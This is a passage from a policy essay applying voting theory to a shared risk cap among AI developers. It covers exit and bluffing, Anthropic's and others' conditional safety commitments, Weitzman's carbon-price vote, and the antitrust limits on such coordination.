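*The Strategy-Proof Provision of Public Goods under Congestion and Crowding Preferences* (Jackson and Nicolò, 2001) gives a similar example with two voters and a scale from 0 to 1. The first voter wants 0, but cares more about having both of them take part than about the level. The second wants 1, and will take part only if the level is at least 2/3. Under the rule, the first voter chooses the level, knowing who will take part at each one, and picks 2/3. If the second voter falsely says it needs at least 3/4, the first picks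 3/4 and the second is better off.

Bluffing is risky for E if it might have to carry out its threat. If A calls the bluff and gets a cap of 1 in 3,000, E must either leave an agreement it would rather stay in or admit that it was exaggerating, which would make its next threat less believable. This risk might deter a developer that expects to vote every year from bluffing.

### When one departure leads to another

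The developers that remain may want to vote again. Suppose D's exit point is 1 in 30,000, so it accepts the honest median of 1 in 10,000. After E leaves, A, B, C and D vote on a new cap. If ties go to the stricter report, the result is 1 in 100,000, and D leaves too. A, B and C then vote for the same cap, so the agreement has three members. If ties go to the laxer report, the four choose C's 1 in 10,000 and D stays.

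Here, breaking ties in favour of the stricter report leads D to leave the agreement, and D is then free to run at 1 in 1,000. The same rule looked like the safer choice when nobody could leave.

*On Societies Choosing Social Outcomes, and their Memberships* (Bergantiños, Massó and Neme, 2017) calls a rule consistent if the members who stay would get the same result by using it again. In a companion note, the same economists find that a form of approval voting is consistent and never forces anyone to stay. Each voter approves every combination of outcome and membership that it likes at least as much as being outside, and the combination with the most approvals wins. But approval voting isn't strategy-proof.

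### When leaving adds a second peak

The possibility of leaving sometimes changes which cap a developer likes best without undermining honest voting. For A, this depends on whether strict limits on the other developers are still useful after E leaves.

The table shows the overall risk measured in two ways, as the risk of the least careful developer and as the sum of all five developers' risks. Every developer in the agreement takes a risk equal to the cap, and E takes a risk of 1 in 100 if it leaves.

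| Announced cap | E's decision | Risk of the least careful developer | Sum of all five risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Leaves | 1% | 1.0004% |
| 1 in 100,000 | Leaves | 1% | 1.004% |
| 1 in 10,000 | Leaves | 1% | 1.04% |
| 1 in 3,000 | Stays | 0.033% | 0.17% |
| 1 in 1,000 | Stays | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 100 | Stays | 1% | 5% |

If only the least careful developer matters, A gets no extra safety from a cap stricter than 1 in 3,000 but still loses some business, so A likes such a cap less the stricter it gets. If the cap is laxer than 1 in 3,000, A likes it less the laxer it gets. A's preferences over announced caps are therefore single-peaked at 1 in 3,000.

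The same is true of B and C. If developers are asked which announced cap they want, taking into account who will leave, all three can honestly answer 1 in 3,000. D still wants 1 in 1,000 and E still wants 1 in 100, so the median is 1 in 3,000. A's vote in the first example was a lie only if A was asked which cap it would want if everyone obeyed it. The median rule still works here, provided that E doesn't profit from its rivals' limits after leaving. But E now determines the cap through its exit point, even though its vote has no effect.

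If the risks add up, A still prefers stricter limits on B, C and D after E has left. A's preferences therefore have two peaks, one at 1 in 3,000, the cap it likes best overall, and a lower one at 1 in 1,000,000, the cap it likes best among those that make E leave.

Suppose a developer as strict as A takes D's place, so that the other four votes are 1 in 1,000,000, 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. If A votes for its true favourite, 1 in 3,000, the median is 1 in 10,000, E leaves, and the summed risk is 1.04%. If A votes for 1 in 1,000,000, the median is 1 in 100,000. E still leaves, but the summed risk is 1.004%, which A prefers. With D in the group instead, A should vote for 1 in 3,000, because that keeps E in. So when a developer can leave, A's best vote depends on how the others vote.

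Because the developers' risks add up, there is also a limit to how much A should concede to keep E. Five developers running at 1 in 500 create a total risk of 1%, about the same as E alone running at 1 in 100 while the other four follow a very strict cap. If E rejected any cap stricter than 1 in 500, A would do at least as well by letting E leave and tightening the cap for the other four. If the total risk depended only on the least careful developer, A would gain from keeping E under any cap stricter than 1 in 100.

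Uncertainty about the exit point can create a second peak even when only the least careful developer matters. Suppose A thinks E's exit point is equally likely to be 1 in 3,000 or 1 in 1,000. A cap of 1 in 3,000 gives an expected risk of 0.52%, since E has an even chance of leaving. A cap of 1 in 1,500 gives 0.53%, because it is laxer but no more likely to keep E in. A cap of 1 in 1,000 is certain to keep E in and gives 0.1%. The middle cap is worse for A than either of the others. If A instead thought all exit points between 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 1,000 were equally likely, loosening the cap within that range would gradually make E more likely to stay, and A's preferences would have a single peak at 1 in 1,000.

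### If departures don't matter to anyone else

Cantala (2004), in *Choosing the level of a public good*, studies a simpler situation. Voters have single-peaked preferences over the level of a public good, such as the size of a park, and opt out if they could do better elsewhere. Those who opt out don't care what level the others have, and those who remain don't care who has left.

Under these assumptions the plain median is still strategy-proof. A false vote can only move the result further from the voter's ideal. A voter that would have accepted the honest result is then worse off, and one that would have opted out still opts out and gains nothing. Each profitable lie above depends on either A caring whether E stays or E caring how strictly the agreement binds its rivals, and this model excludes both.

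However, opting out reduces the number of good rules. According to De, Panda and Pramanik (2026), in *Single-Peaked Domain Augmented with Complete Indifference*, Cantala finds that the efficient and strategy-proof rules depend only on voters' ideals and are a subset of Moulin's family. Jackson and Nicolò note that rules that always select some voter's ideal are important in these results.

A rule that adds a phantom vote in the middle of the scale can produce a threshold that no developer accepts. Suppose A and E are the only voters and the rule adds a fixed vote at 1 in 10,000, which becomes the result. If both find it unacceptable, both leave. Choosing either developer's ideal threshold would have been better for that developer and no worse for the other. The median of an odd number of real votes avoids this problem, as do rules that choose the vote at another fixed place in the sorted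 list.

A developer that leaves can also use its vote to help another developer. If everyone votes honestly, the cap is 1 in 10,000 and E leaves. If E doesn't care about the cap after leaving, it loses nothing by voting for 1 in 1,000,000, which moves the result to B's ideal of 1 in 100,000. B might offer something in return. The earlier guarantee against coalitions ruled out only lies that made every member of a group strictly better off, so it doesn't cover a lie that helps B and makes no difference to E.

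De and colleagues prove which rules prevent such favours when some voters don't care about the result, as might be true of a developer that plans to leave whatever happens. They require that no pair of voters can misreport in a way that helps one without hurting the other. With three or more voters, and if every level can win, the only rules that meet this requirement are those with all the phantom votes at one point, which excludes the plain median. These rules also resist extra votes from affiliates, and they select a preset default if nobody has a preference.

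Nor does the median necessarily beat every alternative in a majority vote, since Cantala observes that there may be no option that does. For example, suppose there are only three caps, and D and E would leave under either of the stricter two:

| Developers | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| A and B | Strict, middle, lax |
| C | Middle, lax, strict |
| D and E | Lax first, with no preference between strict and middle |

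The strict cap beats the middle one by two votes to one, because D and E don't care which of the two wins. The middle cap beats the lax one, and the lax cap beats the strict one, each by three votes to two. If D and E couldn't leave, they would prefer the middle cap to the strict one, and the middle cap would beat both of the others.

Under the median rule, the five honest votes select the middle cap. D and E then leave, which lets A and B outvote C and tighten the cap. The result is therefore less stable than if everyone had to stay, even though nobody had a reason to lie in the original vote.

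### When members care who else takes part

Jackson and Nicolò let voters care how many others take part. The rule chooses both a level and a group of participants. Each voter has a single-peaked preference over the level, and its ideal level doesn't depend on the group's size. Voters left out of the group don't care about the level.

One version of the model assumes that everyone prefers a larger group. Its example is a set of nations negotiating a common standard, perhaps for air pollution. No nation has to sign, but each gains when more do. This resembles a safety agreement among AI developers.

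Suppose a rule is strategy-proof and efficient, and also ignores the preferences of anyone who ends up outside the group. It then has to include everyone every time and choose some voter's ideal level. The plain median of five votes is one such rule. But sometimes a voter will prefer to be outside, so no such rule can guarantee that every participant wants to take part.

A rule could instead choose a level that suits most voters and let the rest leave. Jackson and Nicolò consider a case in which two thirds of the voters want 0, the rest want 1, and nobody will accept a level more than a quarter of the scale from their ideal. Setting the level at 0 and letting the minority leave is efficient. But no efficient, strategy-proof rule that ignores outsiders' preferences can produce this outcome, because a rule that changes the group in response to votes gives someone a reason to misreport.

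When participation is voluntary, a rule that gives developers no reason to lie cannot also be efficient. Jackson and Nicolò prove that such a rule must fix the level in advance. Developers then decide only whether to join, and they have no reason to lie if the rule chooses the largest group in which everyone is willing to stay.

Suppose an AI safety agreement sets the cap at 1 in 10,000, and five developers are deciding whether to join. A will join even alone, B will join if there are at least two members, C will join if there are at least three, D will join only if all five do, and E won't join at all. The largest stable group is then A, B and C, because E refuses and D won't join without E.

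The results are even worse if voters can disagree about the ideal size of the group. Then the only efficient, strategy-proof rules that ignore outsiders' preferences are dictatorial, meaning one voter chooses both the level and the size of the group. This might apply to AI developers if some want every company to join and others prefer a small club that keeps competitors out.

Bergantiños and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for groups that choose among at least three outcomes, without assuming that preferences are single-peaked. They require the rule to be strategy-proof, to adopt any combination of outcome and membership that everyone likes best, and not to depend on the preferences of those outside the group. The only rules that meet these requirements take the voters in a fixed order. The first voter chooses its favourite outcome and group. The second chooses only if the first prefers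 to be outside the group, and so on.

These models don't fit AI developers exactly. A cares much more about whether E stays than about whether B does, while Jackson and Nicolò assume that only the number of participants matters. In both models, outsiders also don't care about the result, but E might profit from its rivals' limits and would suffer from a catastrophe caused by one of them. The impossibility still holds if developers might have other preferences as well as those in the models, because a rule would then have to give them reason to vote honestly in more cases.

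Jackson and Nicolò conclude that if a rule is efficient and gives members reason to be honest, an authority must have the power to enforce it, because some members will not want to take part when the rule requires them to.

### Agreements that nobody wants to leave

The developers could instead look for a rule whose results everyone will accept. Serizawa's *Strategy-proof and individually rational social choice functions for public good economies* studies such rules for a public good that people pay for together. The rule must be strategy-proof, leave nobody worse off than if they hadn't taken part, and meet two further conditions. Every such rule divides the cost by a set formula and uses the minimum-demand principle: each person says how much of the good they want, given their share of the cost, and the group provides the smallest amount requested. People have no reason to lie, as with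 other rules that choose the report at a fixed place in the sorted list.

If strictness is the public good, E demands the least of it, so the closest equivalent for a safety threshold is the rule under which the laxest vote wins. That rule sets the cap at E's vote of 1 in 100, so E has no reason to leave.

Berga, Bergantiños and colleagues (2004), in *Stability and Voting by Committees with Exit*, derive unanimity in a different way. The founders of a society vote on which new members to admit, or which positions to adopt, and may leave if they dislike the result. The paper assumes that a founder's opinion of one candidate doesn't depend on which others get in, and that founders who leave don't care what happens afterwards. The voting rule must admit candidates whom every founder likes and reject those whom every founder dislikes. It must also be strategy-proof, and stable in the sense that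 no founder who stays wants to leave and no founder who has left wants to return.

Only one rule meets all these conditions. It admits a candidate if and only if every founder approves, and under it nobody ever leaves. The proof first shows that all the founders must stay. If a candidate could get in without one founder's approval, that founder might dislike the candidate enough to leave, which would contradict the first step. Berga and colleagues point out that NATO and regional trade associations generally require unanimous or nearly unanimous consent to admit members.

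For AI developers, the candidates could be separate safety requirements, such as outside testing before release or a duty to report incidents, and each developer could veto any of them. The theorem doesn't apply directly to a choice among caps, because a developer that meets a cap of 1 in 10,000 also meets every looser cap, so the choices aren't separate.

The theorem also assumes that every founder prefers the original group to leaving it. Without that assumption there may be no stable membership at all. In one of Berga and colleagues' examples, which we can retell with three companies, each company gets a value from its own membership and from each of the others', and leaving is worth zero:

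| Member | Value to X | Value to Y | Value to Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 10 | −5 |
| Y | −5 | 1 | 2 |
| Z | 10 | −5 | 1 |

If all three are in, Z's total is −2, so it leaves. X is then with only Y, so X leaves too. Z comes back to join Y, so Y leaves. X comes back to join Z, so Z leaves. Y then joins X, and X leaves, leaving Y alone again, so the cycle repeats.

Unanimity prevents departures from a group whose members all want to be there, but it can make the agreement very weak. In the running example, the laxest vote gives a cap of 1 in 100, which is no stricter than what E would do anyway. E would accept a cap thirty times stricter, but if the developers set the cap by asking E for the strictest one it would accept, E would have a reason to say 1 in 100.

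## Ways to keep developers bound to the result

Under the median rule, a developer that can leave the agreement can vote for a strict cap that only its rivals will obey, and its rivals may vote for laxer caps than they want in order to keep it in. Several remedies solve one or both of these problems, but a developer that would rather have no agreement is harder to bring in.

### Voting only after signing

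The agreement could give votes only to developers that have already promised to accept the result. Then E could no longer vote for 1 in 1,000,000 and leave, and A would have no reason to vote for 1 in 3,000 to keep E in the agreement. All five could vote honestly, and the cap would be 1 in 10,000.

However, E now has to decide before the vote whether to take part. Its exit point is 1 in 3,000, so if it foresees a cap of 1 in 10,000, it won't sign. D may then stay out too, because the four remaining votes could produce a cap of 1 in 100,000.

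E is more likely to sign if it can't predict the vote. Suppose E expects a cap of either 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000. In the earlier utility model, it should sign if it thinks the chance of the stricter cap is below about 47%. But E may regret signing once it sees the result, so its promise needs some backing, such as a deposit it loses if it leaves.

### A fixed permitted range

Developers could instead rule out in advance any cap that would make E leave. Suppose the cap has to be between 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 100. Of the permitted caps, A, B and C prefer 1 in 3,000, D prefers 1 in 1,000 and E prefers 1 in 100. The median is 1 in 3,000, and E stays.

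Nobody gains by lying, because no permitted cap makes E leave. The rule also belongs to Moulin's family, since it gives the same results as taking the median of the five real votes and six phantom votes, three at each end of the range.

This works only if the developers' own claims don't determine the range. If the organisers asked developers for their exit points, E could bluff by saying 1 in 1,000, and the range would start there. So the organisers would have to estimate E's exit point from other evidence, such as its past releases or the terms it has accepted elsewhere.

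If they are unsure, they should choose a laxer limit. Suppose E would certainly accept 1 in 2,000, and the overall risk depends only on the least careful developer. Then starting the range at 1 in 2,000 is safer than starting it at 1 in 3,000 if there is more than about a 2% chance that E would reject 1 in 3,000.

In this example, whoever sets the range effectively chooses the cap, because three of the five developers want a stricter cap than the range allows. If E's exit point were 1 in 30,000, the range could start there and the vote would still produce a cap of 1 in 10,000.

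### Minimum-participation clauses

Many treaties take effect only when enough countries have joined. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change needed 55 countries, including developed countries responsible for at least 55% of that group's emissions in 1990. An AI safety agreement could similarly be written to lapse if any of the five developers leaves.

E would then gain nothing by voting for a strict cap and leaving, because its departure would free its rivals from the cap too. The clause also removes A's second peak, because every cap that drives E out now leads to no agreement. If A, B and C know E's exit point, they can all honestly vote for 1 in 3,000.

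A clause like this keeps a developer in the agreement if it would most like to be the only one outside but would rather be bound than have no agreement. But it also gives a veto to a developer that prefers no agreement. After the United States, with 36% of the relevant emissions, rejected the Kyoto Protocol in 2001, the treaty couldn't take effect without Russia. Russia ratified it in 2004, a few months after the European Union agreed to terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization.

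The threat to dissolve the agreement may also be hard to believe. If E left, the other four might prefer a new agreement among themselves to none, and E would know this.

### Making it costly to leave

The utility model shows how large a penalty would have to be. If E could leave without any penalty and run its models at 1 in 100, its utility would be −5.6. The cost of leaving must make up the difference between that figure and E's utility under the cap:

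| Cap | Cost of leaving needed to keep E in |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.4 |
| 1 in 3,000 | 2.4 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.6 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5.9 |

An exit point of 1 in 3,000 therefore implies that E would already lose about 2.4 units by leaving, perhaps because others would trust it less. A further loss of 1.2 units would keep it in at a threshold of 1 in 10,000. The table leaves out any profit E would make from its rivals' limits, which would increase the loss needed to keep it in.

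The strongest pressure would be a law that applies the cap to every developer, because E could then not escape the cap by leaving the agreement. Existing law applies weaker pressure. California requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Developers could write the shared threshold into their frameworks. But a developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, and $1 million is a small sum for these companies.

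Liability could discourage departures. If a model caused harm, a court might treat the shared threshold as evidence of what a careful developer would have done. Governments could also buy AI only from members.

Customers and employees can apply pressure too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. He writes that other companies almost always became more interested in a practice after a few recruits did this. This is an executive's account of his own company's influence, and rivals could adopt these practices without giving up a product launch.

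### Commitments that depend on rivals

Developers can also make their own caution depend on what others do. Appendix A of Anthropic's current policy contains three commitments of this kind. They call a model "highly capable" if it could do everything a big team of leading researchers does, or speed that work up enormously, in a field that matters for international security:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
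|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will very soon have a highly capable model, with clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed while it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that all competitors with such models, now or soon, can make strong arguments of this kind | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay until it can |
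| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Neither promise to delay applies if Anthropic has a close competitor whose safety case is weak. Competition may be most dangerous in that situation. Anthropic says in the policy that it would strongly consider pausing anyway, but it does not commit to doing so.

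This gap may already matter, because Anthropic said in November 2026 that it had met its policy's threshold for automated AI research. That threshold is meant to match the policy's definition of "highly capable". Whether Anthropic has to delay anything therefore depends largely on what it believes about its rivals, and it warns that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies.

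Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI sets its own safeguards but may relax them if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. It must first confirm that the overall risk has changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

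Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework is less specific. It states that some of its measures can protect society only if others provide similar protection, and that whether the company adopts them may depend on what others do.

These commitments set out how a developer will respond to what its rivals do. A developer might accept a threshold of 1 in 10,000 if every rival does, 1 in 1,000 if most do, and no limit if its closest rival stays out. Under the median rule, however, each developer votes for one number, which is easy if it has a single ideal threshold. A developer with conditional responses may still have single-peaked preferences if it knows that everyone will obey the result. If it doesn't know who will stay, no single number covers all these cases.

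A voting rule would have to ask which caps each developer would accept, and with which other members. In the simplest version, only the number of members matters:

| Developer | Smallest group it would join at 1 in 10,000 | Smallest group it would join at 1 in 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 3 |
| D | 5 | 4 |
| E | Would never join | 5 |

The largest stable group has three members with a cap of 1 in 10,000 and all five with a cap of 1 in 3,000. The developers' five ideal thresholds alone wouldn't reveal this difference. But if the developers use the schedules to choose the cap, they again have a reason to bluff. E, for example, can claim that it would never join at 1 in 3,000. Its answers are safe to use only if the cap is already fixed and they determine only who takes part. Real schedules would also need to name companies, because a promise from E matters more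 than one from B.

### The case for and against Anthropic's change

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy was less conditional. The May 2025 version described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The escape clause for competition from less careful rivals weakened that commitment. Williams and Freund recount that the clause began in 2023 as an exception for extreme emergencies, such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe, and that the policy's second version broadened it.

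Anthropic's main argument for the change is that a pause by one company could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence others.

The company also found that its thresholds had not led others to act. By February 2026, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't strong evidence that it was high either. A laboratory trial took so long that more powerful models were available by the time it finished. Some of the safeguards Anthropic had in mind for later models might also be impossible without government help.

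Williams and Freund think it is better for Anthropic to drop the pause commitment openly than to keep a promise it would probably not honour. They add that the company kept its existing safeguards and now publishes more about its internal models. They first reacted negatively to the update but came to view it more favourably.

But they also think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Breaking a public promise to pause would have brought scrutiny, and an actual pause would have been a believable warning because Anthropic would have had to give something up to make it. People are less likely to act if Anthropic publishes a report concluding that the risk is too high but justifies a release anyway. Eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks, and some might use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs.

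Williams and Freund also observe that Anthropic used to start with strong planned safeguards and lower them if rivals fell short. It now starts with weaker ones and will add the stronger ones only if others do or if it has a clear lead. Suppose two developers will each be strict if, and only if, the other is. Both being strict is stable, and so is both being lax. If they start strict, they stay strict until one has a reason to change, but if they start lax, each can wait for the other indefinitely.

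A vote could solve that waiting problem by moving everyone to a stricter threshold at once. It wouldn't help with a rival that prefers to stay lax, the case that worries Anthropic. The change is easier to defend if such rivals exist and a pause would achieve little than if other developers were mostly waiting for someone to go first.

### Weitzman's vote on a carbon price

The economist Martin Weitzman proposed a similar vote to address climate change. In papers from 2014 and 2017, he argued that countries should negotiate one minimum carbon price instead of a separate emissions limit for each country. He imagined a World Climate Assembly that would set the price by majority rule, with one vote per person. Each country would keep the revenue it collected.

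A common carbon price is simpler to negotiate than nearly 200 emissions limits, and it changes what countries ask for. A country negotiating its own limit wants a lax one, because it pays for its own cuts while everyone shares the benefit. If it votes for a higher common price, it also pays more, but every other country has to cut its emissions too.

To see how strong this effect is, suppose there are ten identical countries, and each tonne of emissions does $5 of damage to each of them. Each further tonne a country cuts is steadily more expensive to cut. A country acting alone would set a price of $5 per tonne, since it ignores the damage to the others. If it voted on a common price, it would choose $50, the total damage to all ten. C's ideal shared cap was stricter than its own figure for the same reason.

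Weitzman derived a single-peaked preference for each voter, so the median price beats every other price in a majority vote. He argued that this price would probably be close to the total damage from an extra tonne of emissions, even though countries differ in how much they would suffer from climate change and how much cuts would cost them.

All this assumes that countries accept the assembly's decision. In the example, if one country leaves, sets its own price at $5 and lets the other nine vote, they choose $45:

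| Situation | Net gain to the country that might leave (invented units) |
|---|---|
| All ten obey a price of $50 | 1,250 |
| It leaves and the other nine obey a price of $45 | 2,038 |
| No agreement, with every country at $5 | 238 |

A country gains by leaving the agreement even though every country wanted a price of $50. A clause that ended the agreement after any departure would keep the country in if it believed the others would carry out the threat.

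Other economists focused on this problem. William Nordhaus proposed a "climate club" in 2015, whose members would put tariffs on imports from countries outside it. In his model, no club that cut emissions much was stable without penalties, but small tariffs could keep a large club stable. Peter Cramton, Axel Ockenfels and Steven Stoft supported a common carbon price that each country promises to adopt if the others do. They suggested paying poorer countries to join.

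Christian Gollier and Jean Tirole preferred tradable emissions permits to a common carbon price, partly because governments could undermine the price by cutting other fuel taxes. An AI developer could similarly accept a strict cap and then undermine it by measuring its models' risk too leniently. Gollier and Tirole saw enforcement as essential under either system.

AI companies have a harder enforcement problem than governments do. Governments can impose tariffs on a country that leaves an agreement, but competing companies that agree to punish a rival for leaving may break competition law.

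### Competition law

In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn some agreements, such as price fixing, and judge most others by their overall effect on competition. A claim that competition is dangerous is a weak defence. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that it had to ban competitive bidding because low bids would lead to unsafe structures.

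Competitors can still set standards together, but recruiting extra voters can expose them to antitrust claims. In *Allied Tube* (1988), steel producers had recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against plastic electrical conduit. The proposal to approve it lost by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court held that the producers weren't immune from an antitrust suit. AI developers that enrolled affiliates as extra voters could face similar claims.

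Rival developers have already been sued over coordination on safety. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that four paying subscribers filed a proposed class action in California on 18 September 2026. The subscribers argue that the four companies illegally agreed to slow AI development when their leaders publicly supported Amodei's proposal for a coordinated slowdown. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own. A vote that produced a binding cap would be clearer evidence of an agreement than public statements.

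The companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. As the headline indicates, the administration saw the request as an attempt to keep out competitors. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, had already called for deep suspicion of companies that seek both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, though he was giving a personal opinion (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

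A narrower exemption has some support. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) describes a bipartisan Senate bill from July that would protect laboratories when they share information about threats. The bill would help them pool evidence before a vote but wouldn't clearly cover an agreement on a cap.

Developers may not need an exemption for everything. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman has said OpenAI can start addressing safety without one. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

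Most of the unnamed antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. Some suggested a business review letter, in which the Department of Justice tells companies whether it intends to challenge their plan. Such a letter wouldn't stop private lawsuits like the one in California. The agencies are rewriting their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

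European Union law prohibits agreements that restrict competition unless they meet certain conditions, including that consumers receive a fair share of the benefits. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines offer some protection to sustainability standards. The process must be open, participation must be voluntary, and companies must remain free to exceed the standard. The standard must also not significantly raise prices or reduce quality, unless the participants' combined market share is 20% or less. The guidelines weren't written for AI safety, and a cap that kept leading models off the market might fail the last condition.

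In 2021, the Commission also fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions beyond the legal minimum. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the agreement. The EU's competition chief has argued that competition in AI reduces risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

Under competition law, a shared threshold would probably be easier to defend as an open safety standard that any developer may exceed than as an agreed pace of development. A neutral organiser could collect the votes so that rivals didn't have to exchange release plans. Some penalties for leaving would be riskier. For example, if members agreed not to sell computing power to a developer that left, a court might treat this as an illegal boycott. Governments are in a better position to impose such penalties.

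### Developers outside the agreements

Six companies, all American, have signed the White House accord. That leaves out Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, and Europe's Mistral. The planned Standards Authority may also leave out many developers of open models at first. That could have lasting effects, because a company can't recall a model after people have downloaded it. Joining later would restrict only the company's future releases.

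Several newer schemes are also voluntary. In August 2026, the US government and leading AI companies agreed on a framework for frontier models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the framework's rules are private and that smaller laboratories are unhappy about this. Keeping the rules private also makes it hard for outside developers to commit to them.

In December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were among the companies that signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for responsible development that came out of a meeting with King Charles III. LaCasse describes them as pledges in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. Anthropic has also begun working with outside evaluators with access similar to employees'. They might notice a breach of a shared cap, but that wouldn't give them the power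 to punish it.

Outsiders limit what a shared cap can achieve in the same way as E did after leaving, and members may lose customers to them.

Bringing in Chinese developers would probably require their government's support. ABC News describes several levels of international agreement that Amodei has proposed. He thinks a ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the most feasible. Common testing before release would be harder, and a limit on how fast AI systems can improve themselves would be harder still. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes, but a hotline would not limit the models either country builds.
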